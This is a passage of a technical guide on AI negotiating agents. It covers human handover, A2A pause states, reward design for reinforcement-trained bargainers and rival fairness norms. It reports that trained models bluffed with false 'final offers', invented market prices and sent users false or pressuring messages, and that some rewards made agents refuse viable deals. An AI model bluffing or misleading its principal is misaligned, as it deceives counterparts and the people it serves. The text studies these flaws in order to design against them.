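| Options | Hold the price, lower it to no less than $80, offer a discount for later delivery, take over the talks, or walk away |

The standing offers should include every term and any expiry date, because the person may otherwise accept an offer that is no longer available. The list of concessions helps the person judge whether the agent has been too inflexible. In this case the two sides have moved by almost the same amount, so the stall is unlikely to be the seller's fault alone.

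The list has to include walking away, because a person who receives an alarm may assume that they should rescue the deal. In this example, there is a 68% chance that no deal is possible. The agent can add a recommendation, but the software should display it separately from the facts and check any figures in it.

Giving the person the full transcript is not enough. In the smaller PRESENT test, users who could read the agents' conversation received false or pressuring messages about as often (13.9% of runs) as users who couldn't (13.4%). Having the conversation may have helped users spot these messages, but a busy manager is unlikely to check every claim against a long transcript.

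The handover should also state when the agent needs an answer and what it will do without one. The default can be the usual last-round rule, as long as the agent applies it before the best offer expires. The agent should never relax a limit because the person hasn't replied.

### How people bargain compared with machines

A person who takes over a negotiation brings their own habits. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people with automated bargainers in the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player has private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. The players take turns proposing a swap, such as four red chips for three green ones, and make nine proposals in total. The other two players decide privately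 whether to accept. If both accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade.

The researchers replayed the people's games with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a specialised program. The program lists the values the other players might have, discards those that don't fit their decisions, and proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself. No game mixed people with machines, or different kinds of machine. The figures for single trades in the following table come from the games with three colours.

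| Players | Share of the largest joint surplus with 2, 3 and 4 colours | Proposer's gain per accepted trade | Chips given per chip received |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60%, 59%, 54% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 69%, 62%, 54% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42%, 42%, 37% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Specialised program | 74%, 80%, 73% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

People and GPT-4o did about equally well, but in different ways. GPT-4o offered many chips for few in return, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. People tended to swap equal numbers of chips. The specialised program earned the most although the others often rejected its proposals, so frequent refusals alone are not a sign of failure. Both language models date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current models. People's habits are more likely to have stayed the same.

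Calling in a person can replace one form of rigidity with another. A person may insist on swapping equal numbers of chips because it seems fair, and so miss good trades, just as an agent fixated on equal splits would. Suppose a red chip is worth $0.60 to Anna and $0.90 to Ben, and a green chip is worth $0.50 to both. Anna loses $0.10 if she swaps one red chip for one green chip, but she and Ben each gain $0.30 if she gives two red chips for three green ones. The handover should therefore show the person what each option is worth.

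### Advice, coaching or delegation

Qian and colleagues suggest that people could review the final decisions of automated bargainers. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) later tested something similar with the same game. The 243 participants, in 81 groups of three, played three games, with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash in each.

The Advisor recommended a move, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The Coach commented on a move the person had drafted. The Delegate made a move on the person's behalf, which the person could not veto. People could also choose to act without help in every turn. The comparison group was the people from the earlier experiment, who had reached 53.7% of the largest joint surplus on average.

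| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in joint surplus, in percentage points | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Share of a person's proposals made with AI help | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Proposals that led to a trade | 44.4% | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| Average joint gain per trade | 2.94 | 2.82 | 3.20 |
| People who would choose it again | 44.0% | 15.2% | 19.3% |

People preferred the Advisor, but only the groups with access to the Delegate seemed to earn more. This gain is uncertain because its p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05, after a correction for testing three kinds of help. The comparison group also played at an earlier time. The Delegate's advantage came from better trades rather than more frequent agreement, since proposals succeeded most often with the Coach.

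Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to what they call a human filter, meaning that people changed or ignored good suggestions. With the Advisor, people altered 29.4% of the recommended offers, and about half of these changes made the trade smaller. With the Coach, only 30.5% revised their offer after the feedback, and people kept their decision to accept or reject 96% of the time, even when the Coach recommended the opposite.

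This explains only part of the difference. Accepted proposals made with AI help were worth nearly as much with the Advisor (3.20) as with the Delegate (3.29), and the numbers of these proposals were also similar. The gap was larger for proposals that people made alone, with no AI suggestion to filter, which were worth 2.68 in the Advisor games and 3.11 in the Delegate games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's offers may have improved the whole market, but also that better bargainers may have chosen to play without AI help when the only alternative was to give up control.

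Time pressure may also have contributed. People had 60 seconds per turn, and the model took more than ten of them to respond. This left less time to review a suggestion, while the Delegate needed no review. The result is therefore a reason to avoid asking people to approve every move under a tight deadline. It applies less to a manager who has an hour to answer one well-prepared question. The game had no alarms or calls, so it did not test that case.

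Zhu and colleagues propose a veto window as a compromise, but they did not test it. The agent holds a decision for a short time, then carries it out unless the person objects. This suits small deals within the mandate. For a large or irreversible deal, silence should count as a refusal, because the person may not have seen the message. The benefit also disappears if people feel they have to check every decision.

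### How agent software pauses for an answer

An agent that calls in a person has to pause the negotiation without ending it. A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol through which agents give each other tasks, provides two ways to pause. One is a state called "input required". *A2A Streaming and Async Tasks for Long-Running Agent Workflows* explains that an agent enters this state when it needs more information, a clarification or human approval, and that the state does not count as a failure.

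The other state is "auth required", short for authorisation. In a 2025 version of the A2A specification, it is for agents that need more credentials partway through a task, for example to use another system. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) gives an example from version 1.0 in which an agent stops because restarting a payment service requires approval. In a negotiation, the first state would suit a question such as "May I offer later delivery?" and the second a request for permission to sign.

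AG2's *Advanced*, a guide to a framework for building agents, shows how the pause works. The server, the agent doing the task, sends a question and changes the task's state. The client, the software that assigned the task, passes the question to a function that can ask a person, then continues the same turn with the reply.

An agent that asks a person for guidance has to be careful about who receives the question. Suppose the buyer's agent is the client and the seller's agent is the server. If the seller's agent pauses and asks, "May I go down to $80?", the question goes to the buyer's side and reveals the seller's limit. The seller's agent should ask its own principal through a separate, private task and tell the buyer's agent only that it needs more time.

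The software must not treat a counterpart's claim that the principal has approved a deal as approval. The A2A guidance that AGNTCY quotes takes the same approach to protocol extensions: agents should treat extension data from outside parties as untrusted, and no extension may bypass an agent's main security controls. The software should therefore accept approval only from the principal's own authenticated channel and tie it to the exact terms. If the price or any other term changes afterwards, the agent has to ask again.

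The counterpart's offer can expire while the task is paused. Before calling a person, the agent should check when the offer expires and, if necessary, ask for an extension. If the counterpart refuses and the person can't answer in time, the agent has to fall back on its mandate.

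## How training rewards produce stubborn or yielding negotiators

Training can change an agent's habits by adjusting the numbers inside a model that determine what it writes, whereas code checks, monitors and calls to a person only work around those habits. The developer has to decide which results to reward. A seemingly small choice, such as how to score a failed negotiation, can produce an agent that holds out for too much or one that accepts almost anything.

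### Learning from examples and from results

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on example negotiations. At each turn, the model receives the negotiation so far, and training makes it more likely to write what the example negotiator wrote next. The model learns that negotiator's good and bad habits, but the training doesn't show it how its own offers would have turned out.

In reinforcement learning, the model conducts its own negotiations and a program gives each result a numerical score, called the reward. Training makes the moves in high-scoring talks more likely and those in low-scoring talks less likely. The model can discover tactics that no example contains, but only if it happens to try them. It also learns whatever raises the reward, which may not be what the developer wanted.

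An early example is *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), in which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues had pairs of agents divide books, hats and balls that each side valued differently. Their agent learned through self-play, practising against a copy of itself. Bergemann and colleagues also describe work by Green and Plunkett (2022), who trained neural networks on past eBay transactions. These agents did better than people by opening more aggressively and bargaining longer.

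### Imitation, then reinforcement

Bergemann and colleagues, whose tournament compared finished models, also trained two Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They first trained the models by imitation, fine-tuning them on selected negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the models negotiated against GPT-4.1 and were randomly assigned the role of buyer or seller.

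The researchers tested each model before training, after imitation and after reinforcement. The opponents were GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, neither of which was used in training. Each combination of model, stage, role and opponent covered 400 feasible and 400 infeasible cases, 19,200 negotiations in total. The table shows the results against GPT-4.1 at the three stages in order. The last column counts missed deals as zero, as TERMS-Bench does.

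| Model and role | Feasible cases closed | Surplus share in closed deals | Surplus share in all feasible cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70%, 86%, 70% | 22%, 41%, 20% | 16%, 35%, 14% |
| 8B seller | 80%, 70%, 78% | 33%, 61%, 32% | 26%, 43%, 25% |
| 14B buyer | 97%, 72%, 96% | 23%, 45%, 22% | 23%, 32%, 21% |
| 14B seller | 97%, 49%, 99% | 39%, 58%, 40% | 38%, 29%, 40% |

Imitation training raised the share of the surplus in closed deals in every case and usually lowered the deal rate. Reinforcement learning reversed both changes. Results against o3-mini followed the same pattern. The exception was the 8B buyer, which closed more deals after imitation training. It started as the weakest negotiator, so the examples may simply have taught it to bargain coherently.

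Imitation lowered the deal rate but raised the surplus in six of the eight combinations of model, role and opponent, even with missed deals counted as zero. The surplus fell only for the 14B seller, because it then closed fewer than half of the feasible cases. A developer who looked only at deal rates would have rejected imitation and kept the more yielding models.

Imitation helped most when the buyer had little to gain from a deal. In the fifth of cases where the buyer's limits were lowest, imitation raised the 8B buyer's share of the surplus in its deals with o3-mini from 1.8% to 31.5%. Reinforcement removed this improvement too.

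In infeasible cases, the untrained 8B seller made a losing deal 4% of the time against both GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. Imitation reduced this to 0.5% and 0.25% respectively, but reinforcement raised it to 4% and 6.5%. The 14B seller never exceeded 0.25%. The experiment included only two models, so it can't show whether size made the difference.

### Eight attempts at the same sale

The reinforcement stage used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model negotiates the same case eight times, and the software compares each reward with the average of the group:

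advantage of attempt i = (Rᵢ − R̄) / (σ + 0.0001)

Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, R̄ is the average of the eight rewards, and σ is their standard deviation. The small constant prevents division by zero. Training makes the text the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The reward had four parts:

R = 0.5 × format + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + utility

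Format is the share of the model's messages that contain a readable command, and execution is the share of those commands that run without an error. Consistency starts at 1. It drops by half if the model accepts an offer worse than one it rejected earlier, and by half if it proposes terms worse than those the counterpart has already rejected. Utility is the model's share of the surplus, or zero if the model makes no deal or one that breaks its own limit.

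Suppose the model is the seller in the infeasible house case, where its minimum is $235,000 and the buyer's maximum is $225,000. In four of eight attempts it correctly leaves without a deal, and in the other four it sells for $225,000. It makes no mistakes in format, execution or consistency. The "repaired" reward in the table sets utility to −1 for a deal beyond the model's limit.

| Result | Attempts | Original reward | Advantage | Repaired reward | Advantage |
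|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves without a deal | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | +1 |
| Sells at a loss of $10,000 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |

Under the original reward, all eight attempts score the same, so the model learns nothing from them. But if one message in ten is unreadable in one of the four correct refusals, that attempt's reward falls to 1.45. Its advantage becomes −2.63, while the other seven attempts, including all four losing sales, get +0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small formatting penalty, so training strongly discourages a correct refusal.

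With the repaired reward, the same refusal gets +0.92 despite the slip. If the penalty for a losing sale were 0.1 instead of 1, the refusal would get only +0.13. The penalty should therefore be large compared with the points for format and consistency.

Rewarding every walk-away would be the wrong fix, because the model could also get the reward by leaving when a deal was possible. It might then learn to leave after the first unwelcome offer, as GPT-4o-mini did in TERMS-Bench.

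A penalty also can't correct a mistake that the model doesn't make during training. After imitation training, the 8B seller made losing deals with GPT-4.1 in 0.5% of infeasible cases. At that rate, only about 4% of groups of eight attempts at such cases would include a losing deal. Training can make losing deals rare, but the check in code is still needed to block the rest.

Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for such deals, more varied opponents, and a reward that teaches the model to respect its limit before teaching it to win surplus. They have not yet tested these changes.

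### Why the missing penalty is only part of the explanation

The zero reward for loss-making deals can explain why the 8B seller made more of them, but not why reinforcement reduced the 8B model's share of the surplus in feasible cases, where better deals earned a higher reward. Averaged over both roles, the model won 39% of the surplus against GPT-4.1 before reinforcement and 20% afterwards, even though it had practised against GPT-4.1. Its utility reward fell by half. The 14B model's share stayed at about 30%.

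The points for consistency may have contributed. A model that accepts the first offer has rejected nothing, so it can't later accept something worse, whereas a model that bargains for ten rounds has many chances to be inconsistent. Each kind of inconsistency deducts 0.25, the same as losing a quarter of the surplus. A quick deal with 25% of the surplus therefore scores 0.75 for consistency and utility together, while a long negotiation that wins 45% but includes one inconsistency scores only 0.70.

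The way the software handled long negotiations may also have favoured quick deals. When the record of a negotiation became too long for the model to process, the software ended the attempt and set its reward to zero. This happened in about 3.2% of attempts at the start. Bergemann and colleagues made sure that the ending the software substituted would hardly affect the model, but the zero reward still lowers the group's average. If the other seven attempts in the group score equally, each gets +0.38 just for finishing in time.

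A simpler cause may also be that the reinforcement run started from the untrained models, or lost the effect of imitation early on. Either would explain why most results after reinforcement were within about two percentage points of the untrained models' results. The paper describes successful negotiations as rare in the first 20 steps of reinforcement, and reports that the models initially broke their limits more than 30% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with models that had just learned through imitation to close between 41% and 86% of feasible cases and rarely broke their limits. Testing the model immediately before and shortly after reinforcement begins would settle whether either of these happened.

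### Training a small model to hold firm

Reinforcement learning can also make a model tougher. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using a method they call SocialRL. It covers two price negotiations, two divisions of goods, a job offer and a meeting to schedule. They rewarded only the final result, on a scale from 0 to 1, not format or consistency.

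Before training, the model gave in quickly. In Marketplace, where it buys from a seller, its first bid averaged 96% of its limit, and 62% of its opening messages revealed the limit or budget. After training, the average first bid was 36% of the limit, and the disclosures almost disappeared. Its score, the share of the surplus it won, rose from 0.17 to 0.84.

In the other price task, based on Craigslist listings, reinforcement alone did not work because only 3% of the untrained model's opening bids were below its target price. Hua and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on examples first, which raised this share to 71%, and reinforcement then raised it to 78%. For an item listed at $275 with a target of $209, the untrained model opened at $209 and eventually paid $275. The trained model bid $150 and $165, rejected an offer of $250, and bought at $190.

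Here reinforcement learning added to the gains from imitation instead of undoing them. The model's Craigslist score rose from 0.32 to 0.40 with imitation and to 0.58 with reinforcement. The results may differ from Bergemann and colleagues' because this model could raise its reward only by getting better deals. This is a guess, since the two experiments also used different models, opponents and training methods.

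The model could be trained to be firmer without losing deals. In the game of books, hats and balls, the untrained model often gave in after a rejection or repeated nearly the same proposal until the counterpart left. After reinforcement, 0.5% of games ended without a deal, compared with 4.5% for a version trained by imitation alone. In the camping supplies game, imitation made the model more yielding. It conceded too much in 17.3% of games before training, 29.4% after imitation and 13.6% after reinforcement.

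The trained models also used phrases such as "final offer" and "non-negotiable" more often. The share of messages with such language rose from 1% to 11% for camping supplies, from 3% to 23% for Craigslist and from 2% to 43% for the job offer. Another count in the same paper gives 13.3% for Craigslist. In the game of books, hats and balls, the share stayed at 2%. The messages usually remained polite.

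A reward based only on the result is the same whether the agent stated a real limit or bluffed, so training reinforces any bluff that gets a better deal. Some of the models' references to market prices in the Craigslist task must have been invented, because the task provided no such prices. The principal may never notice the harm in a single sale, but a regular supplier will eventually learn to ignore the agent's final offers, even when they are real.

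### How a reward can make refusing too cheap

The scheduling task shows how a reward can make an agent too rigid. The best available time for the principal scores 1 and the worst scores 0, but failing to schedule a meeting also scores 0. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer a meeting at the worst time to no meeting, although many principals would.

Hua and colleagues compared the trained scheduler with a model trained only on Marketplace. With the trained scheduler, the share of talks that got the best possible time rose from 16% to 38%, and the share that ended in a meeting at a time worth zero to the principal fell from 55% to 9%. However, the share that produced no meeting rose from 8% to 26%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed meeting does, and the reward includes no penalty for one.

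The reward for the job offer and the two divisions of goods follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at a reference result, which represents a fair and efficient deal for that case. If the reference is half of the points the agent could get, a deal worth 50% of those points earns a reward of 0.5, but one worth 20% earns only 0.126.

Suppose also that failing to reach a deal is worth nothing, and that the agent can either accept 20% now or hold out for 50% with a 30% chance of success. Accepting is better for the principal, since holding out yields only 15% on average. But holding out earns an average reward of 0.15, more than the 0.126 for accepting, so the curve encourages the agent to gamble below the reference. This may help if an agent gives in too quickly, but a developer who wants the agent to maximise the principal's average gain should make the reward proportional to that gain.

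These experiments also do not show whether the model can walk away when it should. Every Marketplace case has a range of prices that both sides could accept, and a purchase above the limit scores zero, the same as no purchase. Without cases where no deal is possible, neither training nor testing can distinguish a model that stays within its limit from one that has only learned to bid low.

### When failed talks earn nothing

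A reward can also push negotiators towards agreement. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to resolve moral and practical dilemmas. In one, a therapist learns from a client that an innocent person is in prison. One agent has to protect the client's confidentiality, and the other has to seek justice for the prisoner.

The model talked to a frozen copy of itself for up to seven rounds. GPT-4o-mini decided whether the two had agreed on a concrete plan and, if so, scored a written summary of it from 0 to 5. The score measured how well the plan expanded people's ability to act, a goal the researchers call collective agency. Talks without an agreement got zero. The training method was again GRPO with groups of eight.

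During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 later compared how the trained model and the original resolved conflicts in new dilemmas. In the cases where GPT-5.2 had a consistent preference, it preferred the trained model 57% to 63% of the time.

A zero reward for failing to agree strongly encourages the model to reach some agreement. If seven attempts end in plans that score 4 and one fails, each plan gets an advantage of +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. At an agreement rate of 91%, about half of all groups would contain a failure if failures were spread evenly. In those groups, a mediocre plan can earn a positive advantage just because another attempt failed.

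But the zero reward may not explain the shorter talks. Anantaprayoon and colleagues also trained a version of the model on the same goal without negotiation, so it never received a penalty for failing to agree. Its talks also became shorter, at 1.7 rounds compared with 2.1 for the original model, but the judge preferred the original's resolutions about 60% of the time. Speed is therefore a poor sign of quality, and the researchers warn that faster agreement may mean premature compromise.

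A reward of zero for every failure to agree is defensible when the parties must find some common plan, but it is unsuitable for a sale, where the right result may be no deal. Neither agent in these dilemmas had a reservation value, so the training included no cases where refusing was correct. A buyer's agent trained this way could learn that any contract is better than leaving.

### New rivals and new tasks

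An agent can also learn a habit that works in training but fails in a different market. In the freight tournament of de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, two of the programs, RL and RL2, were small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. They chose prices but did not write messages.

RL, the trained carrier agent from the earlier example, negotiated with one partner at a time during training. Its reward ranged from 0 for a deal at the worst acceptable price to 1 for a deal at its target price, and was 0 if there was no deal. When shippers were scarce, it rarely found a partner and its profit averaged $41 a day, compared with $90 in the balanced market.

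RL was still as skilled at bargaining as before. On days when it found a shipper, it earned roughly $250, compared with about $150 in the balanced market. It lost most of its partners because it demanded prices that a single partner might accept but that cheaper rivals could beat. This fault was not specific to reinforcement learning. A program that searched for good offers without any learning also failed to take rivals into account, and it found a partner on 23% of days instead of 69%.

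RL2 trained against one or two rivals. Its reward was the same 0 to 1 for a deal that won the partner, but −0.15 if it agreed on a price and a rival then got the partner, and −0.5 if the talks failed. As a carrier, it then found a partner on at least 92% of days in every market. But when shippers were scarce, it earned only $36 a day, slightly less than RL, despite finding almost six times as many partners.

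As a shipper in the balanced market, RL2 earned $788 a day, while the other eight programs earned between $1,039 and $1,125. In one recorded round, it opened at about 94% of the highest price it could pay, and its counterparts accepted immediately. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and use. One of RL2's inputs describes how its other negotiations are going, but in training RL2 had no others, so this input always had the same neutral value.

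However, the software also fixed the input at its neutral value in the tournament, so RL2 never received an unfamiliar number. It had simply never learned to hold out when its other talks were going well.

The penalty for failure may matter just as much. The researchers reject the reward as an explanation because both programs received higher rewards for better prices, but RL2 lost 0.5 for a failed negotiation and RL lost nothing. If each program can either accept a deal worth 0.1 or risk failure by holding out for one worth 0.5, RL should hold out when its chance of success is above 20%, but RL2 only when its chance is above 60%. A penalty meant to prevent deadlock can therefore produce an agent that gives away most of the surplus.

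Training a model on one task can also make it worse at another. After Hua and colleagues trained their model on scheduling, its Craigslist score fell from 0.32 to 0.17 and its job-offer score fell from 0.48 to 0.31. But training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.17 to 0.49. When they trained a single model on all six tasks in turn, the final average was 0.627 with scheduling first and 0.562 with scheduling last, although the order of the other tasks also differed.

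### A checklist for rewards and tests

Before training, a developer can write out a few imaginary negotiations, including a quick but poor deal, a slow but good one, a correct refusal and a losing deal. The reward should rank them as the principal would. This takes minutes and would expose most of the problems described above. The reward and the training cases should also meet these conditions:

1. A deal beyond the principal's limit scores clearly below walking away. During training, an attempt that the code check blocks counts as a breach.
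2. A failed negotiation scores what it is really worth to the principal. An extra penalty encourages yielding, while a score equal to that of a poor but useful deal encourages refusal.
3. Training includes infeasible cases, and the agent loses a little if it stays in them until time runs out.
4. Points for format and consistency are too small to outweigh a better price.
5. Timeouts and other technical failures stay out of the average against which the software compares the attempts.
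6. A false "final offer" costs something. Software can detect one when the agent later improves on it.

The tests should then differ from the training in ways that are likely to occur in use:

1. Test the model before training and after every stage, in both roles, and report feasible and infeasible cases separately.
2. Use counterparts that were absent from training, such as another company's model, a script that never concedes, and an agent with a different idea of fairness.
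3. Add rivals that compete for the same deal, and vary how many there are.
4. Change any input that stayed constant in training, such as the deadline, the price range or the number of simultaneous negotiations.
5. Repeat the tests for every other task that the agent performs.
6. Choose the version that wins the most surplus across all feasible cases without making more losing deals, even if another version has a higher deal rate or training reward.

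## Training agents to accept more than one fair outcome

Two agents can each have a sensible reward, keep to their principals' limits and aim for a fair deal, and still fail to agree because they have learned different rules for what is fair. Testing an agent against a copy of itself may never reveal this problem, because the copy usually follows the same rule.

### Two fair deals and no agreement

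Suppose a bakery and a café want to share a delivery van, and their agents have to agree on a timetable. The early timetable is worth $400 a month to the bakery and $100 to the café. The late timetable is worth $200 to each. If the agents don't agree, neither business gains anything.

The bakery's agent learned to choose the deal with the greatest total benefit, so it proposes the early timetable. The café's agent learned to maximise the smaller of the two gains, so it proposes the late one. Each agent would propose the same timetable if it represented the other business, so neither is being greedy. But if both agents stick to their rules, both businesses get nothing. Under a third rule, which picks the option with the largest product of the two gains, they would toss a coin between the timetables.

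| Rule | Recommendation | Bakery's average gain | Café's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | Early timetable | $400 | $100 |
| Largest gain for whoever gains least | Late timetable | $200 | $200 |
| Largest product of the gains | Coin toss | $300 | $150 |

In this case a payment could settle the disagreement. If the bakery takes the early timetable and pays the café $150 a month, each gains $250, which gives them the greatest total and splits it equally. A developer should therefore check whether the agents can add a payment before training them to handle rival fairness rules. Payments don't help if the contract forbids them, or if the parties disagree about the price itself, as the two sides in the house sale did.

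### What counts as a bargaining problem

The van example has the same structure as a game in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, where Stastny, Riché and colleagues introduced the idea of agents that can switch between norms. Two players choose between an outcome worth 4 to one and 1 to the other, and an outcome worth 2 to each. If their choices don't match, both get 0.

The paper defines a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria, where the principals all want to reach one of them but disagree about which. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

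Some bargaining problems have an obvious solution. If the two deals are worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), the game is symmetric, and tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives each side 2.5 on average. Stastny and colleagues argue that every impartial welfare function, meaning one whose ranking stays the same when the parties swap payoffs, recommends the coin toss. In an asymmetric game, such as the choice of timetable, impartial functions can recommend different deals.

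Impartial standards of fairness still rule out some demands. If the choice is between (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second deal has a lower total, more inequality and a smaller gain for whoever gains least. A party that insists on it can't appeal to any impartial rule.

Normative disagreement arises when developers independently train agents using inconsistent welfare functions. A norm, in the paper's sense, consists of the behaviour that complies with it, a test for whether the other side has deviated, and a punishment for deviation. A norm-adaptive policy chooses between several norms according to what has happened so far. For each of these norms, there must be some course of events after which the agent follows it, so an agent that claims to accept equal shares but never acts on this is not norm-adaptive.

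### Agents trained apart

Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two learning methods that usually lead to cooperation. In one, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent considers how changing its own behaviour will affect what the other learns next. Nobody tells the agent which welfare function to follow.

In the other method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the developer chooses a welfare function. The agent learns one policy that maximises this function and another that punishes the counterpart, and it switches to punishment when the counterpart seems to defect. Some of these agents maximised the total reward, while others maximised the total minus a penalty for inequality between the two sides' recent rewards.

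The agents played four games.

| Game | Conflict over which cooperative outcome to choose | Temptation to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | No | Yes |
| Coin Game | No | Yes |
| Repeated choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2) | Yes | No |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the ordinary Coin Game, two players move around a grid and earn a point for each coin they pick up, but a player whose colour matches a coin loses two points if the other player takes it. The asymmetric version has cooperation coins, which the players can only collect together, and disagreement coins, which a player of the matching colour collects alone. The players' combined score is highest if they collect only cooperation coins, but one then earns more than the other. A rule that penalises inequality lets the player who earns less occasionally take a disagreement coin.

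The researchers compared self-play, in which agents that trained together play each other, with cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play each other. A score of 1 means the result is the best possible under at least one of the welfare functions, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

In the two games without a conflict over outcomes, agents from separate runs typically still cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, pairing agents from separate runs lowered scores slightly if they had the same welfare function and sharply if they had different ones.

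The problem can also arise without any choice by the developer. In the repeated choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2), separate LOLA runs settled on different outcomes. Agents from these runs cooperated well with their own training partners but failed to cooperate with each other. A developer should therefore train the same agent several times from different random starting points and pair the resulting agents with each other.

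### Adding a second rule

Stastny and colleagues made the tit-for-tat agents adaptive by giving them a set of welfare functions instead of one. Each agent starts with any function in its set. If the counterpart appears to follow a different welfare function, the agent picks again from its set. It punishes only behaviour that no such function explains. The original agents lacked this check, and in the asymmetric Coin Game they sometimes punished counterparts that were following another impartial welfare function.

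The following scores come from cross-play in that game.

| First agent's rules | Second agent's rules | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | Less inequality | 0.12 |
| Greatest total | Both | 0.69 |
| Both | Less inequality | 0.91 |
| Both | Both | 0.91 |
| Less inequality | Greatest total | 0.92 |

One adaptive agent was enough to prevent most of the loss. Agents with inflexible rules also did well when they swapped rules, probably because each then held the rule that favoured the other side. The first agent would have let the second take some coins alone, but the second never tried to. Rival rules seem to cause losses mainly when each agent holds the rule that favours its own principal.

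Adaptation fails if the two agents have no rule in common, and a long list of rules takes time to search. If both agents have the same two rules and choose at random after each clash, they lose an average of one round before they match, compared with nine rounds if they have ten rules. The paper therefore suggests starting with the rules that counterparts are most likely to follow.

These agents were simple programs and small neural networks, and each knew the other's rewards. In a real sale, each side hides its limit, so an agent may not be able to calculate an equal split or tell which rule the counterpart is following. People also wrote the list of rules and the procedure for switching between them.

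### What later work with language models covers

Anantaprayoon and colleagues tested part of this idea by training a language model to resolve dilemmas between agents with opposing values. During training, the average score of the agreed plans rose from about 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5, while the best scores hardly changed, so the model mainly learned to avoid poor outcomes. But its partner was a frozen copy of the same model, and one judge scored every plan by the same standard. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the model would do with an agent that another developer trained on a different standard.

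Instructions can also make agents more accommodating, as they did for the agents bargaining over a shared road. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) found what it calls constructive reciprocity in 49.5% of successful talks and 19.7% of failed ones in similar negotiations. This is only a correlation. Agents given the same instruction to be fair may also still disagree about what is fair.

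*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models and people can agree without communicating. In one game, two players each assign every disk in a set to themselves or to the other player. If they agree on who gets a disk, that player receives its value; otherwise, both lose 20% of its value. The researchers paired OpenAI's GPT-oss models with the recorded choices of university students.

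| Instructions to the model | Average payoff of GPT-oss-20B | Average payoff of GPT-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Cooperative | 29.9 | 29.1 |
| Greedy | 25.3 | 27.3 |

The model got a lower payoff when it was greedy. However, the students had already made their choices, so they couldn't give in to a greedy player or learn to exploit a cooperative one. Insisting on a preferred outcome can be more profitable in a market where counterparts adapt.

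### When insisting pays

Suppose two agents can agree on either of two deals, worth (4, 2) and (2, 4), and both get 0 if they don't agree. A flexible agent accepts either deal, and two flexible agents choose each deal half of the time, so they average 3 each. An insister accepts only the deal that gives it 4. It gets 4 when paired with a flexible agent, which gets 2, but two insisters never agree, so both get 0.

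If a share x of all counterparts insist, the average payoffs are

insister: 4(1 − x)

flexible agent: 3(1 − x) + 2x = 3 − x

Insisting pays if 4 − 4x is greater than 3 − x, which is true whenever x is below one third.

| Share of counterparts that insist | Insister's average | Flexible agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 33.3% | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
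| 100% | 0 | 2.0 |

A population of only flexible agents is unstable, because a developer can gain by releasing an insister. So is a population of only insisters, because a flexible agent would earn 2 where the others earn nothing. If developers keep switching to whichever type earns more, about a third of agents end up insisting. One negotiation in nine then fails, and agents average 2.67 instead of the 3 they would earn if all were flexible.

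Stastny and colleagues found the same problem with their adaptive agents. An agent that accepts either rule ends up following the counterpart's rule if the counterpart accepts only one. They also derive a limit on how well agents can do without being exploitable. Suppose each agent follows a norm that favours it, and each norm is an equilibrium, so nobody could gain by deviating from it. When the two agents meet, neither can get more than it would under the other's norm, so each gets at most 2 in this example.

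The paper states this limit for every pairing of norms, but its argument holds only when each norm favours the agent that follows it. If an agent's norm favours the other side, the agent may be able to switch norms and get the better deal without giving anyone a reason to exploit it. The high score after the agents swapped rules fits this narrower claim.

### Yielding without inviting exploitation

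An agent can deter insisters by yielding only to recognised norms. In the example with (4, 2) and (2, 4), it would accept a fair coin toss but refuse a counterpart that simply demands 4. The insister would then get nothing, but so would the agent, which could have had 2 by yielding.

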